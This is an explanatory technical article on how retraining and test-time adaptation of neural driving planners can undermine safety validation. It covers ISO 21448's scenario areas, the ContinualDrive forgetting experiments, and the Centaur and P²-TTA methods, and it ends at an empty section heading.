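# Learning after validation in automated driving, and what a deterministic safety supervisor can guarantee

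## What validation covers and how a driving system can learn after it

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) needs a driver who constantly watches the road, which puts it at Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4, with nobody at the wheel. Before releasing either kind of system, a company gathers evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Engineers call this work validation, and it applies to a particular version of the software. But much of that software now consists of neural networks, which companies keep training after release. A newly trained network may drive dangerously in a situation where its predecessor drove well, and engineers can't discover that from evidence about the predecessor.

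### The parts of a driving system

An automated driving system usually has three stages: perception, planning and control. Perception software uses camera images, radar returns and lidar (laser ranging) measurements to estimate where the lanes, vehicles and people are. The planner computes the path and speed for the next few seconds, and the controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. ISO 34502, a proposed procedure for safety evaluation, gives each stage its own category of risk factors. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) puts this procedure into formal logic.

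Engineers used to write planners as explicit rules. Today the planner is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts. A stored set of weights is a checkpoint. Nobody can read the weights and work out how the car will behave near a motorcycle, so engineers treat the planner as a black box and judge it by its output. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed safety methods for machine learning in cars in *Safely Entering the Deep*. They found that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to such networks, although the automotive standard ISO 26262 relies on both.

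Deployed systems blur the three stages. In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, Tesla describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving and argues that the resulting trajectories do not fit rules-based, deterministic regulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that can be trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road layouts as intermediate outputs. These outputs let a separate layer on the vehicle check the trajectories.

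### What validation produces

Validation starts from hazards, which are sources of harm arising from the vehicle's behaviour in a given situation, such as merging onto a motorway too close to another vehicle. Under ISO 26262, as Borg and colleagues explain, analysts rate how probable exposure to the situation is, how far a driver could control the outcome, and how severe the harm would be. Together these ratings set an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development and checking. Engineers then write requirements to control each hazard and test the system against them within the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to drive.

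The results go into a safety case, which Waymo (2023) describes as a formal explanation of how a company determined that its vehicle is safe enough for public roads without a driver. It covers the system, the development methods, the metrics and the validation results. Because those results come from one version of the system, the safety case applies only to that version. If version 12 passed a merging test, the result applies to version 12's weights, and someone has to check whether it also holds for version 13.

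ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers what happens when electronics or software depart from it. It therefore doesn't address a neural planner that runs exactly as built, on working hardware, which can still steer into someone. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It attributes them to insufficiencies of specification, where the requirements are incomplete or wrong, and performance insufficiencies, where the system's technical abilities fall short.

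### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead the system into hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the numbering:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

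Area 2 is the easier of the two hazardous areas to deal with. If developers know that low sun blinds the cameras during a merge, they can add a sensor or forbid the manoeuvre at that hour. They can't do this for area 3, because nobody can write a dedicated test for a scenario that nobody has thought of. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard's approach is to evaluate the known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to argue that the risk from the unknown ones is low enough. The size of each area reflects the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so one common and deadly scenario can carry more risk than many rare and mild ones. One weakness of the statistical argument is that, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods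 for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that an unknown scenario can arise from a new combination of familiar factors, such as heavy rain, glare and a sudden cut-in. Developers may have tested each factor separately but never all three together.

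An unspecified hazard is a hazard that arises in area 3, which means that no requirement, hazard analysis or test for the system covers it. A scenario counts as hazardous when it causes hazardous behaviour, and behaviour depends on the planner's weights. The same road with the same traffic can therefore be in area 4 for one checkpoint and in area 3 for the next. Developers work to shrink area 3 over the life of a product, but a training run can enlarge it again without anyone noticing.

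### Retraining and online adaptation

Post-validation learning is any change to a learned component's parameters after its developers have gathered the evidence for its safety. In retraining, engineers train the component off the vehicle on logged data and deliver the result as a new release. In online adaptation, the vehicle's computer changes the parameters while the vehicle drives.

Companies openly document how they retrain their driving software, and Waymo describes each step. An automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the vehicle did and trains on them. The new version then drives in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes, and Waymo deploys it only after its safety framework has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. This is the company's account of its own process. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving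 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo warns that without a robust Critic, the driving software risks evaluating itself. But the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they could plausibly share a blind spot.

Tesla also retrains its driving software. The release notes for version 14.3, which Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reproduced in April, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage (training by reward and penalty). Later release notes, in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7*, attribute better handling of complex traffic lights to training on hard examples from the fleet.

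The evidence for online adaptation comes from research. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will evolve, describes WorMI, which adapts such a predictive model during use when a robot encounters an unfamiliar setting. The survey also covers AdaWM, which checks for a mismatch between a driving policy and its predictive model during fine-tuning, then adapts whichever is responsible. It is harder to establish whether any production car changes its model's weights on the road, because manufacturers publish little about the software on board.

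Features that look like learning add to the confusion, because some can work without any change to the network. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9*, Tesla cars keep a driver's preferred arrival option and parking position for each destination, which a stored list can do. In July 2026 Elon Musk promised a release that would remember individual preferences more generally. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Will Soon Remember Your Preferences* (2026) presented it as a system that learns from a driver's corrections, but gave no version number or firm date. The promised release could also turn out to use a stored list.

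Where the learning happens and how many vehicles a change reaches are separate matters, though they tend to go together. A retrained release normally goes to a whole fleet, so one bad change reaches thousands of cars, but the company has only one version to test or withdraw. Online adaptation normally stays inside one vehicle, which limits the damage, but after a week of driving every car has its own version, and the laboratory has tested none of them. A company could also retrain a network for one owner from that owner's logs, or collect the weights that individual cars have adapted and combine them for the whole fleet.

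### Two gaps

Suppose a company retrains its planner to merge more smoothly, because passengers dislike hesitation. A few of the new training examples happen to show cars slipping in close behind motorcycles. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h) the old planner used to merge about 30 metres behind a motorcycle, and the new one accepts 15. Nobody asked for that. If the rider brakes at 9 m/s² and the car follows half a second later at 7 m/s², the car needs about 22 metres of initial gap to avoid a collision. The old planner left enough room and the new one hits the rider. (The example and its figures are invented.)

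Two different things could have gone wrong here, and people often run them together.

In one version of the story, the specification was sound. It required a distance of 25 metres behind any vehicle at this speed, including motorcycles, and the old planner passed a test of that requirement. The problem was an evidence gap, meaning that the behaviour changed after the company gathered the evidence. The remedy is to run the old tests on the new planner, which would immediately fail the motorcycle test.

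Learned planners need more retesting after an update than ordinary code does. With ordinary code, an engineer can often trace which functions a changed line affects. Retraining a planner to improve merging, for example, can change all its weights at once, so it is prudent to assume that any behaviour may have changed, including behaviour unrelated to merging. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which tries out its method on the British company Wayve's end-to-end driving system, includes a change impact analysis for every update. Online adaptation is harder to validate because the weights change while the vehicle is in traffic, with no pause to rerun the tests.

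Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy* that assurance depends on context and that nobody can provide it once and for all. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes certification based only on a snapshot from before deployment as poorly suited to systems that change afterwards. Regulators also have rules for changing an approved system, but nobody seems to have a tested automatic procedure for re-certifying one. *Towards Safe World Models* finds little direct evidence for automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems and recommends simpler responses to warning signs: freezing the learning, returning to an earlier checkpoint, narrowing the operating conditions or calling in a human reviewer.

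In another version of this example, the engineers who wrote the merging requirement had cars and lorries in mind, and assumed that the vehicle ahead would brake no harder than their own. On that assumption, only the half-second delay matters and 12.5 metres is enough, so they required 13. No test has a motorcycle braking hard in front of a merging car. The new planner, at 15 metres, meets the requirement and would pass every test the company has. This is the specification gap, a situation that the requirements and tests never covered. A 2021 draft of ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives failure to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front as an example of what an insufficient specification can cause. The draft adds that such an insufficiency may be known or unknown at any given point in a system's life.

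The same requirement was missing from the old planner's specification. The planner had learned its 30 metres from training data, and no document required it. This learned behaviour kept the scenario in area 4. Retraining removed it, and the scenario moved to area 3 and became an unspecified hazard. This case seems to me the most worrying, because the company could not have told from a safe record on the road that anything was missing.

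The two gaps have different causes, so fixing one can leave the other open. Revalidating after every update or permanently freezing the planner would close the evidence gap, but the planner could still meet a scenario missing from the tests. The specification gap closes only when somebody discovers the missing scenario. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that ISO 21448 allows for repeated experiment but still assumes that developers can reach a complete enough specification before deployment. The standard does require monitoring in the field afterwards, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats field evidence as the main source for keeping a safety argument valid. This is sensible, but some of that evidence comes from near misses and crashes.

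The rule "do not hit anything" applies to the motorcycle, but it leaves the hazard unspecified because it gives an engineer no distance to enforce and no test to run. A rule stated in terms of distances and speeds might cover many scenarios without listing them.

A supervisor is a small deterministic program outside the planner that checks every command against fixed, formally stated rules. It either passes the command on or hands over to a baseline controller, a simple fallback that might brake in lane. Borg and colleagues recommended "safety cage" architectures of this general kind in 2018. The onboard checking layer in Waymo's vehicles resembles a supervisor, but Waymo calls it AI-based and says that it draws on reinforcement learning, so it is not a clear example. A supervisor's rules refer to the vehicle's situation and never to the planner's weights, so retraining the planner does not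 make them out of date, and under stated assumptions engineers can prove that the fallback will keep the vehicle safe. A rule that required room to stop behind whatever is ahead, however hard it brakes, would have rejected the 15-metre merge even if it did not mention motorcycles. But if engineers had written the rule on the assumption that nothing ahead brakes harder than 7 m/s², it would have allowed the merge, and the specification gap would have been in the supervisor instead of the planner's requirements.

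## Retraining a planner already in service: the ContinualDrive experiments

A planner that learns to merge more smoothly can lose an older behaviour, such as keeping a safe distance when it pulls in behind a motorcycle. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a neural network adapts to new data and its performance on what it learned earlier drops sharply. Training adjusts each weight to reduce the error on the new data, even if older behaviour relied on the previous value. *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between keeping old skills and learning new ones, which compete for the same parameters.

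Much of the driving research on forgetting concerns predictors, which forecast where other road users will go. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced forgetting in such predictors by 22.71% on average by mixing selected old examples into the training. Researchers usually measure forgetting against a network's performance just after it learned a task. A company about to release an update needs to compare it with the checkpoint already in its cars, to find out whether the update drives better and which scenarios it fails that the old checkpoint passed. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for two planners on their ContinualDrive benchmark.

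### Planners, data and update methods

PlanTF learns to plan by imitating human drivers. Diffusion Planner starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory in ten steps. Both take a list of nearby objects, a map and a route as input, so they don't have to interpret camera images. Li and colleagues used the official published weights for Diffusion Planner as the checkpoint in service, and trained their own checkpoint for PlanTF on 300,000 samples.

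The new training data came from nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving with a simulator. The researchers sorted 413,939 samples into seven groups, such as "waiting for pedestrian to cross" and "stationary in traffic". The planner trained on one group at a time, for 20 passes each, and each resulting checkpoint counted as a candidate for release. The researchers used an eighth group, high-speed driving, only for testing.

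The group names describe their contents poorly. In the group named for following a lead vehicle, 92.8% of the training samples have no lead vehicle, and the training samples in the pickup and drop-off group all come from car parks. Each group's results therefore cover a mixture of scenes.

Li and colleagues compared four ways of updating a planner:

- Full fine-tuning changes every weight, about 2 million in PlanTF and 6 million in Diffusion Planner.
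- Adapter tuning freezes the original network, inserts small new layers called adapters and trains only those. They amount to 1.62% of PlanTF's weights and 0.61% of Diffusion Planner's.
- Replay also trains adapters, but keeps 512 random samples from each finished group and mixes them into later training.
- Gradient projection trains adapters too, but removes the part of each weight change that would disturb earlier groups.

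Gradient projection rests on a piece of linear algebra. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, so a change ΔW alters the output by ΔW·x. If ΔW·x is zero for the inputs that matter to an earlier group, the layer treats that group as before. The method finds the main directions of those inputs, stores them as the columns of a matrix U, and replaces the gradient G (the direction in which training would move the weights) with

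G(I − UUᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this by any column of U gives zero. The protection was incomplete here, because the method stores at most 16 directions per layer and because the optimiser rescales the gradient after the projection. In one run that the researchers traced, about 10% of the update to the adapters' input weights leaked back into the protected directions.

Replay and projection protect only groups that have already appeared in the new data. Neither method kept data from the planner's original training. A company that still has that data could replay it too, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

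Two planners and four methods gave eight combinations. The researchers ran each one three times, for a total of 24 core runs. Two runs of each combination used the same group order with different random seeds, and the third reversed the order.

### Closed-loop results

In closed-loop tests, the planner's output drives a simulated car, and the planner replans from wherever the car ends up. Li and colleagues simulated 64 scenarios of 20 seconds each, 56 of them from the seven training groups. They measured driving quality with nuPlan's closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 1, and also counted passes. To pass, the car must cause no collision, stay on the drivable area, keep to the right direction and make at least a fifth of the expected progress. A failure can therefore mean a collision or just too little progress.

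These are the results of the main run, with the groups in forward order and the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements:

| Planner and method | Score | Change (95% interval) | Passes lost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF in service** | 0.528 | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | −0.270 (−0.395 to −0.149) | 19 | 4 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | −0.150 (−0.263 to −0.039) | 12 | 4 |
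| Replay | 0.454 | −0.074 (−0.182 to +0.036) | 9 | 5 |
| Gradient projection | 0.406 | −0.122 (−0.216 to −0.035) | 9 | 3 |
| **Diffusion Planner in service** | 0.823 | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | −0.286 (−0.395 to −0.179) | 14 | 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | −0.505 (−0.623 to −0.378) | 28 | 2 |
| Replay | 0.828 | +0.005 (−0.042 to +0.062) | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient projection | 0.832 | +0.009 (−0.054 to +0.074) | 1 | 3 |

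Full fine-tuning roughly halved PlanTF's score. Adapter tuning did even more damage to Diffusion Planner, which passed 48 of the 56 scenarios before the updates and 22 after. With replay and gradient projection, Diffusion Planner performed about as well as it had before the updates.

No method measurably improved on the checkpoint in service. Li and colleagues computed 96 intervals for the final change, one for each combination of 24 runs, two measures (score and pass rate) and two kinds of simulated traffic. In the second kind of traffic, other vehicles react by a simple car-following rule. None of the 96 intervals lay wholly above zero. PlanTF got worse in every run even though it passed only 32 of 56 scenarios at the start, so Diffusion Planner being too good to improve can't be the whole explanation.

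Li and colleagues could easily have missed a real gain of 0.05, because they estimate that a test on 56 scenarios reliably detects only changes of about 0.17 or more for PlanTF and 0.14 or more for Diffusion Planner. They later tested the eight main-run checkpoints on a panel of 720 scenarios, 630 of them from the training groups. Every checkpoint scored below its predecessor in service, including the two that had looked level earlier. Diffusion Planner scored 0.851 before the updates, 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with gradient projection. These results make a missed improvement less likely, but they are not independent confirmation because the larger panel includes the original 64 scenarios. The researchers also give no intervals for it.

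To see how much training on one group after another contributed to the losses, Li and colleagues also trained each planner on all seven groups shuffled together. PlanTF with full fine-tuning then scored 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 instead of 0.318, but no jointly trained planner beat its own starting score. Sequential training seems to explain much of the losses, but something else must explain why joint training didn't improve any planner. The researchers call the joint runs a reference, not a control, because the learning-rate schedule changed along with the order of the data.

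The one partial exception is a set of 18 further runs using LoRA, which trains small additions to the network's attention layers. Four of those runs ended with scores above the checkpoint in service, by at most 0.022. A difference that small is within the noise of a 56-scenario test, but the researchers fairly left LoRA out of their verdict.

### One update that did most of the damage

After Diffusion Planner with adapters had trained on six of the seven groups, its score was still within 0.04 of its starting value. The score fell by a further 0.468 after training on the last group, "stationary in traffic".

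In the reverse order, this group came first. The planner's trajectories again became far worse, but the next update undid 88% of the damage, and the run ended at 0.776. When the researchers put the group fourth, the planner collapsed at the fourth update and recovered at the fifth. The group did damage wherever it was placed, and the order determined only whether a later update repaired it. A company that ships regularly might release the broken checkpoint in the middle of such a sequence, and a study that reports only the last checkpoint would not show the problem.

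The experiments don't establish why this update did so much damage. The group's name suggests that the planner learned to stand still, but only 4% of the group's training samples carry the stationary-in-traffic label. The group's size doesn't fully explain the damage either, because with 10,000 samples for every group, this update still did about half the damage, far more than any other.

This update harmed Diffusion Planner's performance on the other groups between 1.75 and 2.02 times as much with adapters as with full fine-tuning, even though adapters leave over 99% of the planner's weights untouched. Replay removed nearly all of the damage when the group came last, but gave no protection when it came first, because there were no earlier groups to store samples from.

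### Why open-loop error improved while the driving got worse

Open-loop testing takes much less computation. The planner receives a recorded situation and produces one plan, and a program measures the average distance in metres between that plan and the path the human driver took. The plan is never carried out, so the test does not need a simulator.

By this measure, 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs ended better than the checkpoint in service, but the closed-loop score fell in all 12. In the main run with replay, for example, the error of PlanTF's initial eight-second plan fell from 4.3 to about 2.8 metres, while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

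The two tests can disagree because distance from a human's path is a crude measure of safety. Suppose a human driver stopped one metre before a crossing. A plan that stops two metres before it and a plan that stops right at its edge have the same error, but the second leaves less room for a pedestrian. Open-loop testing also leaves out the consequences of the planner's own mistakes. If a simulated car drifts slightly to the left, its next plan starts from a position that may appear nowhere in the human recordings, and the errors can build up. These are general properties of the tests. Li and colleagues document the disagreement but do not trace it to a particular mechanism.

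A company that approved PlanTF whenever its average open-loop error fell would have approved those six runs. Each run failed 7 to 12 of the 32 scenarios that the old checkpoint had passed, and passed 2 to 8 of the 24 that it had failed.

Open-loop error is still useful for detecting severe failures, but it can't establish that a planner has improved. When Diffusion Planner collapsed with adapters, its open-loop error rose from about 3 metres to 11, a change large enough to notice without a simulator.

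### Why backward transfer missed the loss

Backward transfer is a standard measure of forgetting. It compares a planner's final score on each group with its score just after it trained on that group, which is the learning endpoint. Write Q(i, j) for the score on the j-th group after the i-th update, with Q(0, j) for the checkpoint in service. For seven groups:

Backward transfer = (1/6) × the sum over groups 1 to 6 of [Q(7, j) − Q(j, j)]

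Change at the learning endpoint = (1/7) × the sum over groups 1 to 7 of [Q(j, j) − Q(0, j)]

Final change = (1/7) × the sum over groups 1 to 7 of [Q(7, j) − Q(0, j)]

Adding and subtracting Q(j, j) inside the last sum gives

Final change = change at the learning endpoint + (6/7) × backward transfer

The factor is 6/7 because no update follows the seventh group, so the planner has had no chance to forget it.

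Any loss that is already there when the planner finishes training on a group goes into the endpoint term and never into backward transfer. Suppose PlanTF scores 0.60 on a group while in service. Updates on other groups drag that down to 0.40, training on the group itself brings it back to 0.45, and it stays there. Backward transfer is zero, and the planner is 0.15 worse than the one in the cars. (These figures are invented.)

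Over the 12 PlanTF runs, the closed-loop score had changed by −0.130 at the learning endpoint, and the final change was −0.135. Backward transfer was −0.007, with an interval from −0.096 to +0.086, which a researcher would normally report as no detectable forgetting. In the main run, the first update accounted for 44% to 93% of the endpoint loss, depending on the method. In all 24 runs of both planners, closed-loop scores on groups the planner had not yet trained on were on average lower than those of the checkpoint in service.

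Backward transfer is a valid measure of whether a planner kept what it learned during the updates, and PlanTF mostly did. But it doesn't measure what a company needs to know when deciding whether to replace the software in its cars.

### What an average leaves out of a release decision

Even when the comparison uses the right checkpoint, the average pass rate can hide changes in individual scenarios. The 12 PlanTF runs give 576 cases in which the researchers could compare the result on a scenario just after training on its group with the result at the end of the run. The planner went from pass to fail in 116 cases and from fail to pass in 117, so about 40% of the outcomes changed even though the pass rate barely moved.

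Some of that churn would have happened anyway. Two PlanTF runs with the same method and data but different random seeds differed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much changing the seed alone alters the results before attributing lost scenarios to an update. This helps identify the cause, but it matters less for the release decision, because a car that now fails a scenario is no safer if the seed was responsible.

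PlanTF with replay illustrates the problem. Its average change was −0.074, with an interval that includes zero, so a release rule based on averages might treat the result as a tie. But the retrained planner failed nine scenarios that the old checkpoint passed, and passed five that the old one failed. A safety case has to account for particular hazards, so a pass gained for one hazard can't make up for a pass lost for another. If the nine losses involved pedestrians, for example, five gains in awkward parking wouldn't offset them.

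An average over the new data's own groups also misses losses in situations outside that data. Before the updates, Diffusion Planner passed all eight high-speed scenarios, which were never part of its new training. In the main run, it passed three after full fine-tuning and one after adapter tuning. Eight scenarios are a small sample, but the drop is large, and engineers who retested only the situations they had retrained for would have missed it.

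Li and colleagues recommend judging each update by its closed-loop results, comparing it with the checkpoint in service, listing every scenario that goes from pass to fail, and keeping a group of scenarios out of training as a check. A company that did all this would have much of the missing evidence for the scenarios in its test set, but it would have no result for the braking motorcycle if the set didn't include that scenario.

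### How far the results carry over

Neither planner was driving real cars. Li and colleagues simulated a series of updates by dividing up existing nuPlan recordings, so the data did not arrive in the order a fleet would have collected it. The recordings were all of ordinary human driving. Training instead on corrections of a fleet's own poor driving, as Waymo describes, might well improve a planner more and damage it less.

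The planners also received ready-made lists of objects. In a system that learns everything from camera images to trajectory, retraining could change what the car perceives as well as how it plans, but these experiments did not test this. They also did not cover learning during the drive, since all the training took place between simulated releases.

The training recipe probably made some of the losses worse. Li and colleagues kept the last checkpoint from each round of training, whereas a company would normally test several and discard the bad ones. Diffusion Planner's official weights are a running average over many training steps, which tends to smooth out erratic changes. They did not maintain such an average during the updates, and they say this may have contributed to the collapse. PlanTF started from their own, fairly weak checkpoint, so its scores provide little evidence about a planner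 that a company would put on the road.

For these reasons, we can't use the size of the losses to estimate what would happen in Tesla's or Waymo's fleets. A company would surely catch a planner that had dropped from 48 passes to 22. I worry more about Diffusion Planner with replay, which gained one pass overall on the 56 scenarios but fell from 558 passes to 547 on the 630.

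## Changing a planner's weights during the drive: Centaur and P²-TTA

In the ContinualDrive experiments, each update produced a checkpoint that engineers could test before any car used it. Test-time training, a form of online adaptation, instead changes the planner's weights between driving decisions, using frames the sensors have just recorded. Nobody has labelled those frames with the right answer, so the method needs an error signal that doesn't depend on labels.

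*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses the planner's own uncertainty as that signal. It builds on Hydra-MDP, a planner that uses camera and lidar data to score the same 8,192 trajectories every time. The scores estimate, for example, whether a trajectory would cause a collision or leave the drivable area. The car follows the trajectory with the best combined score, but that trajectory can be an outlier, chosen by mistake when similar trajectories score badly. At one roundabout, Hydra-MDP picked such an outlier, which would have taken the car left into oncoming traffic.

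### One step of test-time training

Centaur updates the planner as follows:

1. It samples 100 of the trajectories, favouring those that do well on average in the training data.
2. It picks five reference trajectories (sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right) and groups each of the 100 with the nearest one.
3. It adds up the predicted scores in each cluster and divides by the total, which gives five shares that sum to 1.
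4. It computes the entropy of those shares, and the gradient of that entropy with respect to the weights.
5. It averages the gradients from the last four frames and moves the weights one small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.
6. The updated planner scores the trajectories for the current frame.

With p₁ to p₅ as the shares, the cluster entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

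The entropy is 0 when one direction has the whole score, and ln 5, about 1.61, when all five have equal shares. The trajectories are clustered because many of the 8,192 are nearly identical. Without clustering, lowering the entropy would penalise any direction with many nearly identical trajectories, such as straight ahead.

Suppose the summed scores, from sharp left to sharp right, are 2, 10, 2, 24 and 2. The shares are 0.05, 0.25, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05, and H is 1.10. If training changes the sums to 1, 6, 1, 31 and 1, H falls to 0.76. (The figures are invented, and a real step would be much smaller.)

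Exchanging left and right in this example leaves the entropy unchanged, so the entropy doesn't depend on which direction is safe. Differentiating H shows that, if the cluster scores could move freely, a step would raise those with a share above e^(−H), here 0.33, and lower the others. The largest share is never below that threshold, so the step tends to strengthen whichever direction was already ahead. This corrects an isolated bad trajectory when most of the score lies elsewhere, but makes the error worse when most of the score lies in the wrong direction.

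Sima and colleagues froze the perception layers and changed only the part of the network that produces the scores. The gradients come from past frames, so a second processor could compute them while the planner runs.

### Centaur's results on navtest and navsafe

The navtest benchmark has 12,146 frames of recorded driving. The planner produces a single four-second plan for each frame, and a simulator scores it. The PDM score multiplies the collision and drivable-area scores by a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort. Sima and colleagues also tried a fallback that replaced the plan with one of 20 generally good trajectories whenever uncertainty was high.

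| | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP | 98.4 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 93.9 | 90.3 |
| Hydra-MDP with fallback | 99.7 | 99.5 | 10.4 | 98.9 | 65.3 |
| Centaur | 99.5 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

Most of Centaur's gain is in time to collision. On the official leaderboard, where it ranked first in March 2025, it averaged 92.1 over three training runs. A version with a different entropy measure averaged 91.9, a difference within the run-to-run variation of both. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the test-time step than from the specific clustering method.

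The fallback's poor figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Sima and colleagues also report how well the uncertainty measures detect failures, and from those rates the fallback should have replaced about 32% of the plans. Even if the car had stood still under every replacement plan, average progress could not have dropped below about 55. The reported failure rate also conflicts with the table. They define a failure as a PDM score of zero and put the share of failures at 15.6%, which would cap Hydra-MDP's average score at 84.4, but the table gives 90.3. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the comparison is weak evidence against fallbacks. This fallback also reacted to the planner's uncertainty and never checked distances or speeds.

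High cluster entropy flagged 62.8% of the failures, so more than a third occurred while the planner was fairly certain, though these detection figures may be of limited value.

The researchers then assembled navsafe, a set of 229 difficult navtest frames in ten categories. Centaur scored higher than Hydra-MDP in nine of them. The score rose from 32.6 to 76.5 at roundabouts and from 43.3 to 83.6 in overtaking, though those categories have only seven and eight frames. The published overall scores, 56.5 and 74.1, don't match the category results. Weighting each category by its number of frames gives about 49 and 69, which is still a large gain. But the researchers searched for these frames by sorting clips by Hydra-MDP's performance, which may have made Hydra-MDP look worse than it would on a neutral set of hard cases.

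The exception was yielding, for example to pedestrians, where the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Eleven frames are too few to establish that Centaur yields worse. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the five clusters represent directions and none represents braking, so the entropy may barely reflect uncertainty about whether to stop. The Centaur paper does not test this explanation.

They describe their evaluation as open loop and leave closed-loop tests to future work. Each navtest sample gets only one update, so the results don't show what thousands of updates in a row would do.

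### P²-TTA: updating perception and planning together

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, let the changes accumulate. Their method, P²-TTA, is for distribution shifts, meaning conditions that differ from the training data, such as dense fog. Fog makes a network less certain about the objects it detects, and the planner inherits the errors. An update that only makes detection more confident could settle on the wrong object, and the planner would then react to it. P²-TTA therefore minimises the sum of two losses:

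- The perception loss is the average entropy of the detection confidences. A confidence of 0.5 has the highest entropy, and confidences near 0 or 1 have almost none.
- The planning loss is the squared distance between the car's measured position and the position that the planner would have predicted for this moment from the previous frame.

Tests on UniAD, one of the planners in the study, support using both losses. With heavy image noise, its collision rate was 0.95% without updates. Updating on the planning loss alone improved the predicted path but raised the collision rate to 0.99%. Updating on the perception loss alone lowered the rate to 0.83% but left the path almost unchanged. Updating on both lowered the rate to 0.72% and improved the path the most.

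Accumulating updates is risky because consecutive frames resemble each other. Thirty frames of one foggy street are closer to one sample repeated thirty times than to thirty independent samples. If the gradient is slightly wrong on the first frame, it will probably be wrong in the same way on the next, and the errors can accumulate because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

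P²-TTA limits this drift in three ways. It changes only the scale and offset values in selected normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. In UniAD, these are 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters. The average share across six planners is about 0.01%, based on the paper's parameter counts, although its text gives 0.11%, apparently because a figure in parts per thousand was written as a percentage. The method also keeps a running average of the weights, combining 80% of the old average with 20% of the newest weights, and clips every changed value to within 0.005 of that average. It accepts an update only if the planning loss on the latest observation goes down, and otherwise restores the previous weights.

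For one planner, SparseDrive, adaptation without these safeguards increased the path error in frames 21 to 25 of a scene compared with no adaptation, while the full method reduced it.

### What P²-TTA recovered, and on which shifts

Fang and colleagues measured recovery, the share of the damage from a distribution shift that adaptation undoes. They averaged it over six planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives:

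| Shift, at high severity | Path error recovered | Collision rate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian image noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| GPS and heading errors with motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

One planner, CoIRL-AD, raises the figure in the first row from about 25% to 36.4%, even though its improvement was small. Image noise added only 2 centimetres to its path error, and P²-TTA removed 95% of that increase.

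The fog, snow and noise in these tests are computer-generated effects added to clear images. For a more natural shift, SparseDrive was trained only on Boston data and tested in three parts of Singapore. The collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25% in One-North and from 0.51% to 0.47% in Holland Village, compared with 0.01% in Boston.

The method depends on measured positions, so measurement errors make it less effective. When the researchers added GPS errors with a standard deviation of 4 metres and heading errors of 10 degrees, adaptation no longer improved UniAD's path.

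The nuScenes recordings also supply a human driver's path, which a self-driving car wouldn't have. The position in the planning loss is therefore where a competent person took the car, and each update trains the planner slightly to imitate that person. When the planner itself drives, the car goes roughly where the planner sent it, so a match between the car's position and the plan is poor evidence that the plan was good. The closed-loop results therefore matter more, but there are few of them. On ten simulated routes with heavy image noise, all five planners tested got a better driving score. Three had collisions on fewer routes, and two on the same number. Where Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations, they reported the best one.

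### What happens to the safety evidence

Neither team studied certification, so the consequences below are inferred from how the methods work.

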